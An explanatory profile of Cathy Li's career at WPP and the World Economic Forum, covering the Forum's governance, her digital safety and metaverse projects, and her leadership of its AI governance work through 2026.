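# Cathy Li: career and role leading artificial intelligence work at the World Economic Forum

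## The World Economic Forum and its Executive Committee

Cathy Li is Head of the Centre for AI Excellence at the World Economic Forum, a Geneva foundation that holds a yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. She joined the Forum in 2018 from WPP, a London advertising group, and has led its work on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. She also sits on the Forum's Executive Committee, which ranks lower in the organisation than its name suggests.

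Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy in Geneva, founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 as a not-for-profit foundation, which it still is. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* gives its purpose as "providing a trusted global platform for public-private cooperation". The Associated Press, in *World Economic Forum offers Lagarde its top job* (2026), called it "a think tank and event organizer". The Forum has offices in Geneva, Beijing, Mumbai, New York, San Francisco and Tokyo, and divides its subjects among 11 centres, one of which Li runs.

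Companies pay for most of this as members and partners of the Forum. In the *Annual Report 2025–2026*, its president, Alois Zwinggi, reported a record 973 partners, 5% more than a year earlier. The source of the money matters for a technology programme like Li's because a firm that sells AI can be a paying partner and also have its chief executive as one of the trustees who oversee the Forum. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, has been a trustee since January 2016 (World Economic Forum, 2016). It makes sense to read the Forum's publications on AI as work done alongside industry, not as outside scrutiny of it.

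The Forum holds meetings and publishes reports, but it cannot make law, license a product or fine anyone. By Zwinggi's count, nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries came to Davos in January 2026. Between meetings, the centres run projects and publish reports that governments and companies are free to ignore, so a framework for governing AI from Li's centre is only advice. The Forum's official description can mislead on this point. It calls itself the International Organization for Public-Private Cooperation, a status that Switzerland recognises, and the heads of the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund sit on its board. Unlike those two bodies, the Forum is not based on a treaty between states. Its trustees do not bring their institutions' authority with them, since the Forum says that they represent no personal or professional interests on the board.

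### Trustees, Managing Board and managing directors

The Board of Trustees is the Forum's highest body. It protects the Forum's mission, oversees its work and chooses its chair. In principle, half of the trustees come from business and half from international organisations and civil society. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 28 trustees in September 2026 came from business and 13 did not, counting Al Gore, who also chairs an investment firm, as a politician. At a video meeting in late June 2026, the Forum's leaders proposed a smaller board with power concentrated among fewer people, but the trustees rejected the idea, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026).

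The Managing Board is below them. The Forum calls it its executive body on the page *Our leadership and governance*. The board's members share responsibility for running the organisation, represent it to outsiders and report to the trustees. The five members in September 2026 were Zwinggi, Mirek Dušek, Jeremy Jurgens, Gim Huay Neo and Saadia Zahidi.

Since 2025, a group of eight managing directors has ranked between the Managing Board and the Executive Committee. Each leads a particular area, such as finance, communications or a pair of centres. Every member of the Managing Board except the president also has the title "Managing Director", so only the heading above a person's name shows which of the two groups they belong to.

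In April 2025 Schwab, then 87, resigned as chair and trustee, and the board appointed its vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, as interim chair (World Economic Forum, 2025). Schwab left during an inquiry into alleged misconduct, and the Forum later cleared him of material wrongdoing, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026). Brabeck-Letmathe resigned in August 2025, and the trustees elected two co-chairs, Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug maker Roche.

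The presidency is a separate and more operational job, according to Swissinfo's *WEF Chief Executive Brende Steps Down Amid Epstein Links*. Børge Brende, a former Norwegian foreign minister, held it from 2017 until February 2026, when he stepped down over his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The co-chairs said an investigation had found no concerns beyond those already disclosed. In the *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026), they named Zwinggi, a senior manager at the Forum since 2010, interim President and CEO and promised a search for a permanent successor.

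Zwinggi is president, but it is unclear whether his appointment is still interim, since the word has been removed from his biography on the Forum's website but remains on the governance page. Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank and already a trustee, will probably be the next chair. The trustees voted unanimously on 4 December 2026 to offer her the post, according to Morningstar's *World Economic Forum Offers Chair Job to Christine Lagarde* (2026). She plans to accept if the bank's ethics committee agrees, and would start in the second half of March 2027. Fink and Hoffmann will stay on until then.

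### Li's place on the Executive Committee

The best evidence of Li's membership of the Executive Committee comes from lists the Forum published between 2024 and 2026 on its staff page and in its annual reports. The date of each list matters because the committee and the tiers above it changed size.

| Date of list | Managing Board | Managing directors below it | Executive Committee | Li's title |
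|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 7 | none | 37 | Head, AI, Data and Metaverse |
| September 2024 | 7 | none | 37 | Head, AI, Data and Metaverse |
| May 2025 | 6 | 8 | 28 | Head, AI, Data and Metaverse |
| June 2025 | 6 | 8 | 29 | Head of AI, Data and Metaverse |
| September 2026 | 5 | 8 | 37 | Head, Centre for AI Excellence |

In April 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance* page listed 37 members of the Executive Committee. Li was among them, with a title that covered AI, data and the metaverse (shared virtual spaces that people enter through headsets or screens). The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), published that September, also listed 37 members, as one manager had joined and another had left.

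The larger change came before May 2025, when the same staff page listed 28 committee members. Twelve people from the April 2024 list had left the committee and three had joined. Six of the twelve (Kiva Allgood, Matthew Blake, Sebastian Buckup, Rhiannon Evans, Uxio Malvido and Stephan Mergenthaler) had been promoted to managing director, and the other six no longer appeared in the published leadership. The remaining two managing directors, Sheba Crocker and Maroun Kairouz, had not been on the 2024 committee.

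Li kept her seat and title through this reshuffle, but the committee dropped from the second rank below the trustees to the third. In 2024, only the Managing Board ranked between the committee and the trustees. A year later, the managing directors did too. Six of them had been Li's peers, including Mergenthaler, whose new title included AI. A biography that calls Li a "member of the Executive Committee" therefore describes a higher-ranking post if it dates from 2024 than if it dates from mid-2025 or later.

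After that the committee grew again. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) describes the organisation as of 30 June 2025 and lists 29 committee members. By 1 September 2026, when the *Annual Report 2025–2026* was published, nine more had joined and one had left, bringing the total back to 37. The later report lists Li as Head, Centre for AI Excellence. She is one of 24 people on both the first and the last of these lists. Between the two, the Forum changed its chair twice and its president once.

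The lists show that Li had joined the Executive Committee by April 2024, but she may have joined well before. The Forum's statement of its leadership at 30 June 2022 covers only the trustees and a nine-member Managing Board, so her absence from it does not show that she had yet to join.

At the Forum, the Managing Board is the small group around the chief executive that takes the main decisions, a role that many companies give to an executive committee. The Forum describes its Executive Committee only as part of the executive leadership that manages its activities. Consistent with that description, the committee's members in September 2026 included the heads of five subject centres, Li among them, along with managers for Africa, Latin America and other regions, and the people in charge of media relations, legal compliance and event management. Li's seat shows that the Forum counts her among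 its senior managers and has given her a part of the organisation to run, but not that she has a say in decisions about the Forum as a whole.

The head of a Forum centre appears to have run it from day to day and answered for it to someone more senior. In May 2025 Roberto Bocca, a committee member, was Head of the Centre for Energy and Materials, while Neo, on the Managing Board, had the same centre in her title. The centres for health and for urban transformation also each had a head on the committee and a managing director above. The Forum did not publish reporting lines with these lists, so this is an inference from the overlapping titles.

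### The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

From 2023 to 2025, Li's post was in the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), which the Forum opened in San Francisco in 2017. The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" comes from Schwab, who used it for the present wave of digital, physical and biological technologies and as the title of a bestselling book.

The Forum has its own technology centre, a department with Forum staff, and a network of affiliated centres, most of them national, which work with it under the same name. In May 2025 the department came under Jurgens, a member of the Managing Board who also had charge of the Centre for Cybersecurity. The Forum had separate staff for dealing with the affiliates. Its annual report of September 2024 lists Buckup as Head of Network and Partnerships for the "Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network", and lists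 Li separately for AI, data and metaverse. An affiliate can have its own legal body and need not be tied to a country. Brende's biography of April 2024 lists a board seat at the Technology for Ocean Foundation, which it pairs with the "Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Ocean".

The distinction still matters because the network has kept growing since the Forum moved its AI work into the Centre for AI Excellence in 2025. On 22 January 2026, the World Economic Forum announced five new Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Someone who works "at C4IR" may therefore be employed by an affiliate rather than the Forum. Li was on the Forum's staff and led one field within its own centre, which Jurgens was responsible for as a whole.

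## From WPP advertising agencies to the Forum's media work, 2005 to early 2023

Li spent about 13 years with WPP, whose agencies make advertisements, buy space for them and advise companies on publicity. She started there in 2005 and worked in London, New York and Beijing, according to BRINK News' *Cathy Li*. She also has an MBA from Columbia Business School in New York. She studied for it from 2011 to 2013, according to the author note to her *How to build an economically viable, inclusive and safe metaverse* (2022), which the South African trade site The Media Online republished from the Forum. Humantic AI's *Cathy Li*, a data broker's profile, gives the same years. They fall within her time at WPP, so she either studied while working or took time away. Her first degree does not appear in any public biography.

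### Work at WPP

The Forum's biographies describe Li's years at WPP by type of work. An earlier version of one, *Cathy Li*, lists five types: digital media buying, data and analytics, content, strategic consulting and financial communications.

Financial communications means advising companies on what to tell investors and the business press, for instance when they publish results or face a takeover. Strategic consultants advise on larger choices, such as which customers a brand should target. Content teams make articles, films and events for a brand instead of ordinary advertisements. Analysts measure who saw an advertisement and what they did next. Digital media buyers use those figures to choose the websites, search engines and social networks where they buy advertising space.

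Media agencies routinely handle content, analytics and buying. MEC, an agency in WPP's GroupM division, advertised all three in Microsoft's *MEC Italia*. Specialist firms usually handle financial communications, so Li probably worked for several WPP companies, though her biographies do not name them or say which job she did in which city.

Only Humantic AI, which sells profiles of potential customers to salespeople, gives details of individual posts, and it cites no sources for its profile of Li. According to that profile, she was Head of Content for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the digital agency Possible from September 2015 to August 2016, then Digital and Data Partner at the media agency Wavemaker from October 2016 to September 2018.

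Two trade reports make the first post plausible but don't confirm it, since neither mentions Li. Possible belonged to WPP in June 2015, as Wicks reported in *Digital agency Possible announces key hires in move to strengthen integration* (2015), and had a London-based chief executive for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to LBBOnline's *POSSIBLE appoints Darin Brown as EMEA CEO*.

The dates of the second post need correcting. Wavemaker was still new in November 2017, when China Daily's *Wavemaker set to make waves* (2017) described it as the product of a merger between two agencies, MEC and Maxus. If Li started in October 2016, she must have joined one of those agencies and stayed through the merger.

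The Forum calls Li a former "Partner at GroupM", probably because of her post at Wavemaker, whose parent company was GroupM. China Daily described GroupM as the world's largest advertising media company by billings. The Forum seems to have taken "Partner" from her agency title and replaced the agency's name with the parent's. Agencies commonly use "partner" as a senior job grade, and WPP was a listed company, so the title does not imply that Li owned part of the business, as a partner in a law firm would.

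### Media, entertainment and sport at the Forum

Li joined the Forum in 2018, in November if Humantic AI is right. Kirstine Stewart, a Canadian who had run Twitter's media operations in North America, was appointed head of media and a member of the Executive Committee, so the broker is wrong to list Li in both positions from the start. Stewart started on Monday 19 November, according to Playback's *Kirstine Stewart to head media for World Economic Forum*.

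From 2018, Li was Head of Media, Entertainment and Information Industries. Stewart, as "Head of Platform", led the Forum's whole media programme. Li most likely managed relations with companies in these industries and reported to Stewart, although the Forum has not published the reporting line.

Stewart told Playback that the work involved bringing together media businesses, from film producers and publishers to advertisers, to agree on solutions to shared problems. She also wanted more partners and members for the Forum, particularly in China and on the American West Coast. Li's years in advertising and in Beijing suited this work. Stewart said the companies she would deal with included WPP, Li's former employer.

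By June 2021, "Sport" had replaced "Information" in Li's title. She had succeeded Stewart by July 2022, when her byline on The Media Online was "head, shaping the future of media, entertainment & sport; member of the ExCom". The byline also shows she was on the Executive Committee 21 months before the April 2024 list. Bylines on the Forum's site can't be used to date these changes because the Forum updates them. For example, her June 2021 article now has the title she received in 2023.

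Her earliest well-documented project at the Forum was a study of whether people would pay for news and entertainment. In the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Understanding Value in Media* (2020), Stewart and David Kenny, chief executive of the research company Nielsen, thanked Li and a colleague, Stefan Hall, for "spearheading this work". In October and November 2019, Nielsen surveyed over 9,100 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, China, India and South Korea. The Forum also consulted around 100 media executives. Fewer than half of those surveyed paid for media, but willingness to pay was rising, according to the World Economic Forum's *Less Than Half Pay for Media, News and Entertainment* (2020).

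The survey ended just before the COVID-19 pandemic, which soon became her main subject. Her articles from 2020 and 2021 on the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li* page cover trust in the media, the fall in advertising, and online lessons for the 1.2 billion children whose schools had closed. She also wrote about the growth of harmful material online, the subject of her first large project.

### The Global Coalition for Digital Safety

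The Forum launched the Global Coalition for Digital Safety on 29 June 2021 to bring governments, regulators, technology companies and campaign groups together to address harmful online content. The World Economic Forum (2021) tasked it with exchanging good practice on new safety regulation, coordinating action against online harms and promoting digital media literacy. Its early members included ministers from Ukraine and Indonesia, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the head of the British communications regulator Ofcom, and Microsoft. Speaking for the Forum at the launch, Li said the coalition would help reduce "the consumption and distribution of material that is causing harm", especially to vulnerable people.

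She and Farah Lalani explained the reasoning the same day in *Why we need a global framework to regulate harm online* (Li and Lalani, 2021). They argued that health misinformation, child sexual exploitation and violent extremism all exposed the same weaknesses in how platforms worked.

One weakness was that platforms mostly reported how many items they had removed, a number that could rise because of better detection, a stricter rule or more harmful material. Some also reported "prevalence", the share of all views that went to harmful content. Li and Lalani objected that a platform can have low prevalence overall while users of one ethnic group or gender see a great deal of abuse. They proposed looking at the supply side too, for example by publishing the 10,000 most-shared links with the number of views for each.

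They found a similar lack of standards for recommendation systems and complaints. An audit of Amazon had found that 10.47% of its recommendations promoted misleading health products, and that these ranked above products debunking the claims. There was no industry standard for how quickly or accurately a platform should respond to users who complained about a removal or suspension. The Forum had worked with more than 50 experts to develop a remedy that combined minimum thresholds for harm, recommendation systems open to audit, limits on the use of personal details and adequate complaint procedures.

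Li and Lalani were more cautious about who should enforce all this. They accepted that privacy and safety can conflict. When Facebook stopped scanning messages in the European Union because of stricter privacy rules, referrals of child abuse material from the EU fell by 46% in three weeks. They also warned that laws demanding fast removal, such as Germany's Network Enforcement Act, could lead companies to remove too much. They argued that whoever decides, government or company, needs checks on its power, which is reasonable but leaves open the hardest question of who should decide.

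According to Global Partners Digital's *GPD joins Global Coalition for Digital Safety* (2022), the coalition had 31 members by February 2022, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. It published its Global Principles on Digital Safety in January 2023. The working group that wrote them included Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, some of the companies with most to lose from strict rules. It also included the regulator Ofcom, the UN human rights office, the human rights group Global Partners Digital, and WeProtect Global Alliance, which fights child abuse online.

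Li presented the resulting principles with two members of the coalition, Gregoire and Drennan, in *A new set of global principles is advancing digital safety* (2023). Under the principles, governments that support them should distinguish illegal content from lawful but harmful content and regulate the two differently. Online services should publish a human rights policy, check regularly that they follow it and consider safety when they design a product. Governments and services should both base their decisions on evidence and work with others.

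These commitments are looser than the 2021 framework. The summary by Gregoire and colleagues has no thresholds for harm, no audits of recommendation systems and no standards for complaints. Organisations could support the principles by following them in their decisions and promoting them to others, but the article described no way to check whether they had done so. The general wording probably made it easier for companies, regulators and campaigners to agree. The coalition was also working on more practical outputs, including a toolkit of safety features and a framework for assessing risk.

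The World Economic Forum later reported that the Global Coalition for Digital Safety had more than 40 members and had published five reports. Li's role was more senior oversight and public advocacy than daily management, at least by October 2023, when dig.watch's *World Economic Forum* (2023) listed Agustina Callegari as the Forum's project lead for digital safety. The coalition still exists, and the Forum's *About the Global Coalition for Digital Safety* places it in the centre that Li now heads.

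### Defining and Building the Metaverse

Li's other large project, Defining and Building the Metaverse, began at Davos on 25 May 2022, seven months after Facebook renamed itself Meta and made virtual worlds its main ambition. It started with more than 60 companies, academics and civil society groups also taking part. The project had a governance track, on rules and standards for safety, privacy and movement between virtual worlds, and a "value creation" track, on how the metaverse might change industries and who would gain or lose. The World Economic Forum's *New Initiative to Build An Equitable, Interoperable and Safe Metaverse* (2022) quoted supporters from Meta, Microsoft, Sony, Walmart, Lego and the headset makers HTC and Magic Leap, and cited a forecast of an $800 billion market by 2024.

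Many of these companies had products to sell if the metaverse succeeded. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, acknowledged the problem at the launch and said that technology companies must not shape the metaverse on their own. Yet the first people whose views Li gathered were mostly from business. In the article republished that July, she noted that only 16% of Americans could define the metaverse, then presented eight executives' explanations of it. Seven of them had endorsed the project at its launch.

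The eighth, Philip Rosedale of the virtual audio company High Fidelity, was by far the most critical. He warned that civilisation was "likely to fail" if surveillance-based advertising spread into three-dimensional spaces, and he wanted a ban on many types of advertising business. Li, who had worked in digital advertising for years, published the warning without comment.

Li gave her own views on the metaverse in December 2022 on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, whose host introduced her as the project's leader. She defined it as an "immersive, interoperable and synchronous digital world", built from virtual reality and possibly digital money and identities. She saw it as a continuation of the shift from physical to digital life rather than a destination, so she thought parts of it already existed.

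Much of the interview dealt with interoperability, the ability to move between virtual worlds with one's data and possessions. Li compared it to email, where a Gmail user can write to a Yahoo user because both services follow the same protocols. A player, however, cannot take a sword from Call of Duty into Minecraft. She did not want governments to require such links, arguing that companies would build them where they had value and that customers would demand some of them.

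The email comparison only partly supports that conclusion. Email users can change provider and still write to the same people because the protocols are open and shared. The company running a dominant virtual world might earn more by preventing users from taking their possessions elsewhere, even if they wanted to leave. Li expected market forces to settle the matter but did not address this possibility.

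She gave governance a larger role in safety. Headsets could collect biometric data, more connected devices would give attackers more targets, and existing dangers to children would carry over. She wanted "proper guardrails" for security, privacy and digital identity. Most of her examples of benefits came from industry and medicine. Factory planners could test a production line on a digital copy before changing the real one, and surgeons could rehearse on a virtual model of a patient.

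Li was less confident about timing. She repeated the forecast of $800 billion by 2024, but later in the interview she called the metaverse "still far away" and thought it might arrive only for her children's generation. Both can be true only if the forecast counted products people already bought, such as games and headsets. Her broad definition allows for that, but it makes the prediction hard to test because almost any growth in digital life would count as progress towards the metaverse. She also said she would not be surprised if some of the predictions proved wrong.

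The project's first two papers appeared at Davos in January 2023. *Interoperability in the Metaverse* came from the governance track and *Demystifying the Consumer Metaverse* from the project's other track. By then the project had more than 120 partners, according to the World Economic Forum's *How to Build a Metaverse for All* (2023), and involved more than 150 people, according to IT-Online. *Interoperability in the Metaverse* stressed that users should be able to move smoothly between the physical and digital worlds, taking their data, assets and identities with them.

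Papers on the metaverse's social implications and on privacy and safety came later. The Forum linked to both in the notes to its podcast episode *Is the metaverse still a thing*, about whether attention had moved to generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Li's job also moved toward AI in 2023.

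## Leading AI, data and metaverse work, 2023 to 2025

Li became Head of AI, Data and Metaverse in 2023, most likely in April. She still ran the Forum's media, entertainment and sport work at Davos that January, when she discussed the metaverse in the *Interview Of The Week* in The Innovator, an online magazine about technology and business. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) lists her among its managers under the new title as of 6 September.

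The evidence for April comes from a data broker and a newspaper. The broker, Humantic AI, dates the change of post to that month, again without citing a source. The newspaper, the Dubai-based Khaleej Times, is better evidence. It ran an opinion article on generative AI that Li and Schwab published on 24 April through Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers. The byline gives Li's new title. Project Syndicate may have updated its own note on her since, but a newspaper rarely changes the byline on a syndicated article after publication. The text must date from April because it describes a summit on 26–28 April as still to come.

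### Kay Firth-Butterfield and the change of post

Kay Firth-Butterfield, an English barrister and former part-time judge, led the Forum's AI work before Li. The Forum recruited her in 2017 to head its AI and machine learning platform, and she led a team there for about six years, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*. She was still Head of AI and a member of the Forum's Executive Committee in January 2023, when The Innovator interviewed her at Davos about using AI to predict wildfires.

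Firth-Butterfield left the post in 2023, according to the introduction to a 2026 interview in The Innovator, which does not give the month. She is not on the Forum's September 2023 list, so she had left the committee by then. If Li started in April, Firth-Butterfield probably stepped down at about the same time.

Kay Firth-Butterfield stayed in the Forum's wider network at first. Her speaker page for Les Rencontres Économiques, a 2023 conference in France, lists her as chief executive of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, one of the Forum's affiliated C4IR centres. By November 2023 she was running her own consultancy, and the advisory firm Cantellus Group described her as the Forum's former Head of AI when it appointed her as an adviser.

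Li's post was broader than the one Firth-Butterfield had left. It combined AI and data with the metaverse, which Li already worked on, and she kept her digital safety work. Nobody on the 34-member committee of September 2023 had her old title for media, entertainment and sport, so the Forum had either dropped that post or moved it to a lower level.

The Forum's reasons for choosing Li have to be inferred. Through the digital safety coalition and the metaverse project, she had spent two years discussing rules for new technology with Microsoft, Google and Meta, all of which were now building generative AI. That experience probably counted in her favour. Although her title was in media, in practice she was already managing technology work. In their April article, she and Schwab presented the digital safety coalition as one of the Forum's contributions to governing AI and digital services. She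 had much less background in AI itself than Firth-Butterfield, who had worked on AI ethics since 2014.

According to the World Economic Forum's current biography of Li, she has "served as Head of AI, Data and Metaverse" since she arrived in 2018. The biography omits her media post, so a reader would think she had led the AI work since 2018, when Firth-Butterfield was in charge of it. An earlier Forum biography is more accurate because it says Li "previously" led media, entertainment and sport, but it also dates the AI title to 2018, several years before she held it.

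### Duties in the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

In autumn 2024, Li told The Innovator that she was responsible for AI, data economy and policy, digital safety, digital trust, the metaverse and, most recently, digital public infrastructure. The last of these usually means shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services. Li and Schwab had described a Forum initiative on digital trust as a way to ensure that technologies like AI serve the public.

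She called this "everything about digital technology, from content to protocol", which was a slight exaggeration. She did not name the quantum computing network at C4IR, the Forum's technology centre, or the centre's EDISON Alliance, which worked to give more people access to digital services. According to dig.watch, the digital trust initiative belonged to the Centre for Cybersecurity. Jurgens was responsible for both centres by May 2025, so the initiative may have moved between them or involved staff from each.

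Sources disagree about her rank within C4IR. The World Economic Forum, in a biography from this period, and The Innovator both called her Deputy Head, while Humantic AI lists her as "Co-Head". "Deputy Head" is better supported because Li signed a Forum white paper with that title in October 2024. She had signed a set of papers without it in January 2024, so she probably became deputy head between those dates. The Forum left the title out of its staff lists even after she had started using it, so those lists can't settle the question.

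The World Economic Forum's directory of experts for Davos in January 2024 listed Li as the person to contact about AI, data and the metaverse, in English or Mandarin. By May 2025, the Forum also had a "Chief Technology Officer and Head of Artificial Intelligence", Mergenthaler, while Li was still Head of AI, Data and Metaverse. As a managing director, Mergenthaler outranked her. It is unclear how the two divided the work, although a chief technology officer normally looks after an organisation's own systems. Because "head of AI" could refer to either of them that year, Li's full title is clearer.

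### How the AI Governance Alliance began

The Forum's main AI programme during these years was the AI Governance Alliance, since renamed the AI Global Alliance. It grew out of the April 2023 summit in San Francisco, which Li and Schwab had promoted in their article. They wrote that the chance to guide generative AI was "closing fast" and listed dangers including disinformation, bias, inequality and possibly a threat to human existence. More than 1,000 technologists had just signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Li and Schwab treated the letter as a reason for governments, companies and others to agree on shared guidelines, with removing systematic bias as a top priority, but did not take a side on the pause.

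C4IR held the summit with AI Commons, a non-profit group. The summit's four co-chairs came from AI Commons, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, IBM and LinkedIn. The World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023) recommended labels showing where content came from, audits, and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. Participants also wanted wider access to data and computing power. Li and Schwab had asked for attention to job losses as well, but the Forum's list of recommendations did not cover them.

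The alliance followed on 15 June 2023. The World Economic Forum (2023) said it aimed to produce practical recommendations for the responsible design, development and use of generative AI. Jurgens spoke for the Forum at the launch, so Li was not yet the alliance's public face. She and Jurgens argued for the alliance in the World Economic Forum's *We must come together to ensure an AI future* (2023). They wrote that proposals from the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies were promising but not enough, given how quickly the technology was spreading, and that governments and companies had to work together across borders.

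The Forum had started a similar group, the Global AI Action Alliance, in January 2021, when Firth-Butterfield led its AI work. That alliance began with more than 100 organisations and $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Its steering committee included both IBM's chief executive and the head of the International Trade Union Confederation, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*. At the 2023 launch, all four outside endorsements came from technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM.

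### Tracks, members and publications

The alliance started with three tracks, covering safe systems and technologies, how organisations apply AI, and governance and regulation. IBM and Accenture, which both sell AI consulting, helped to lead the alliance as "knowledge partners", according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*. Knowledge partners usually contribute research and staff to the Forum's reports. Gasser, a professor at the university, was one of the alliance's academic members.

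Membership grew quickly. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series*, published in January 2024, reported that the alliance had over 250 members from more than 200 organisations. Li put the number of organisations at over 390 in autumn 2024. By early 2025 there were more than 600 members from over 460 organisations, according to dig.watch. The member figures probably count individual people, since they exceed the number of organisations. Li named OpenAI, Inflection AI, Cohere and Databricks among the participating companies. She also said the Forum had invited over 30 governments to join the work, which leaves open how many accepted.

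The Forum brought members and others together at an AI Governance Summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Li gave the attendance as over 180 leaders in an article for the World Economic Forum, while Brookings' *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023) put it at over 200. Participants discussed how to coordinate policy when the technology was changing so fast, and what national AI strategies could do about its risks.

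The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series*, published in January 2024, was the alliance's first major publication. Li and Jurgens signed the foreword with executives from IBM and Accenture. The governance paper compared countries' responses to generative AI and called for cooperation to stop their rules from diverging. It also argued for fair access to the technology, especially for poorer countries.

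Li told The Innovator that the programme was "not just about governance" and had come to cover all the Forum's AI work. She considered it important to encourage companies to adopt AI responsibly, since many were already using it. Through a new track on "inclusive AI", the programme asked governments to check their national strategies against eight components: data, computing power, models, applications, talent, innovation, industry and governance. Members published a primer on AI agents in December 2024, then a series on AI in different industries and a "blueprint" for national competitiveness in January 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*.

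### The white paper on governing generative AI

The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, published in October 2024, is the best example of how the alliance worked. The governance track's working group prepared it with Accenture for policymakers and regulators. Li signed the foreword with Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer.

Li told The Innovator that the working group had over 110 members from 27 countries and that the project drew on more than 700 written comments, 20 one-to-one interviews and six community meetings. She saw these as a way for members to reach consensus. The figures show extensive consultation for a white paper, but they are weaker evidence that it was balanced, because they don't break down participants by sector or show whose comments changed the text.

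The paper offers a "360-degree" framework that addresses gaps in regulation, the different problems that governments, companies and others face, and the speed of technical change. Its recommendations include steps for governments to take before they write new AI laws or create new authorities. Li said that several chapters examined whether rules for generative AI could fit with existing digital laws, such as the European Union's ePrivacy Directive and Digital Markets Act. Considering existing laws first is useful for regulators, since a chatbot that handles personal data already falls under privacy law in many countries. It also suits companies that want to avoid new rules.

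### Accountability, uneven regulation and training

In the same interview, Li said generative AI made it harder to decide who should answer for harm. She argued that with "classic AI" people knew the input and could predict the output, but that nobody fully understood what happened inside a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. This overstates the contrast, since many older neural networks were also hard to interpret. Her practical point is stronger. One company may build a model and another may turn it into, say, a medical advice service. If the advice is wrong, the law has to divide responsibility between them. Li did not propose how to do this.

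She also worried that some places would have strict rules while other countries became "a sort of Wild West", and she called for governments to coordinate. She reported that companies feared strict or fragmented rules would raise their costs and slow adoption. Intellectual property was among the most disputed issues because countries had different industries to protect, which makes harmonised rules hard to achieve. Coordination would also not guarantee strict rules, since a weak global standard would be as consistent as a strong one.

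Li's interviewer, Jennifer Schenker, suggested that most regulators had no technical background and struggled to keep up with their daily work. Li accepted that training them would "not be easy". Governments would first have to work out which courses they needed and who the real experts were, she said. A brilliant AI researcher might not understand a country's strategy well enough to help carry it out. She suggested that officials join the alliance as a "shortcut". Reliable information was typically scarce for six to 12 months after a new technology appeared, she said, and officials could learn faster by talking with their peers. She also recommended clear guidance and regular work on what might come next.

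### Industry's influence and the members-only rule

Under Li's shortcut, officials would learn about AI partly from the companies they might have to regulate. This risks regulatory capture, where an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve its interests. Although the alliance could not write laws, it could shape what officials knew before they wrote them. According to dig.watch, its safety track consisted largely of chief science officers and AI producers. Accenture helped produce the alliance's main paper on regulation.

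Li wanted industry to have a strong voice. She proposed formal channels for companies and governments to develop flexible rules together, and said that sharing knowledge would help regulations "align with industry needs". There is good reason to consult companies, since they know how their systems work and would have to carry out the rules. Li also wanted to hear from every kind of business that used AI, as well as from technology firms. But a business that buys AI can have different interests from a person whom an AI system harms. Civil society groups and academics in the alliance could speak for such people, although Li does not make clear how much influence they had.

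Schenker, who had judged a Forum start-up award for 20 years, also asked whether companies had to be Forum members to join. "To be part of the alliance you need to be a member," Li replied. She added that the Forum had over 900 partners, offered webinars to its "digital members" and had tried to "democratize the knowledge". Her reply was more about access to information than influence. A small company outside the Forum could read the finished white paper, but it could not join the alliance and help write the next one.

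## Heading the Centre for AI Excellence since 2025

Li became Head of the Centre for AI Excellence in the summer of 2025, probably between July and September. At the end of June the Forum still listed her as Head of AI, Data and Metaverse. In September she signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a guide for companies and governments, under her new title. The new title also appears in the text of an article about the guide, the World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025), which is better evidence than a byline because the Forum's bylines can change.

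Humantic AI dates Li's new post to April 2025 but lists her in the old one until July. A July start fits the Forum's own lists much better. The Forum may have chosen her in April and changed her public title later, but its May 2025 staff list includes neither the new title nor the centre.

The centre seems to date from the same summer. The World Economic Forum described ten centres as of 30 June 2025, none of them for AI, and placed the AI Governance Alliance in C4IR. C4IR still had that name in July, and Jurgens still headed it, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jeremy Jurgens*.

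Li is probably still Head of the Centre for AI Excellence, and "Senior Director" is probably her staff grade. The World Economic Forum listed her as "Head, Centre for AI Excellence" in its annual report of 1 September 2026. The heading of her page on the Forum's site was "Head" in September 2025 and is now "Senior Director, Centre for AI Excellence", but the biography beneath it calls her Head of the centre and a member of the Executive Committee.

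### The division of C4IR

In June 2025, C4IR had 14 global initiatives and more than 400 business partners, according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The Forum then moved four of its programmes to Li's new centre: the AI alliance, the Global Coalition for Digital Safety, the Connected Future Initiative and the Technology Convergence Initiative.

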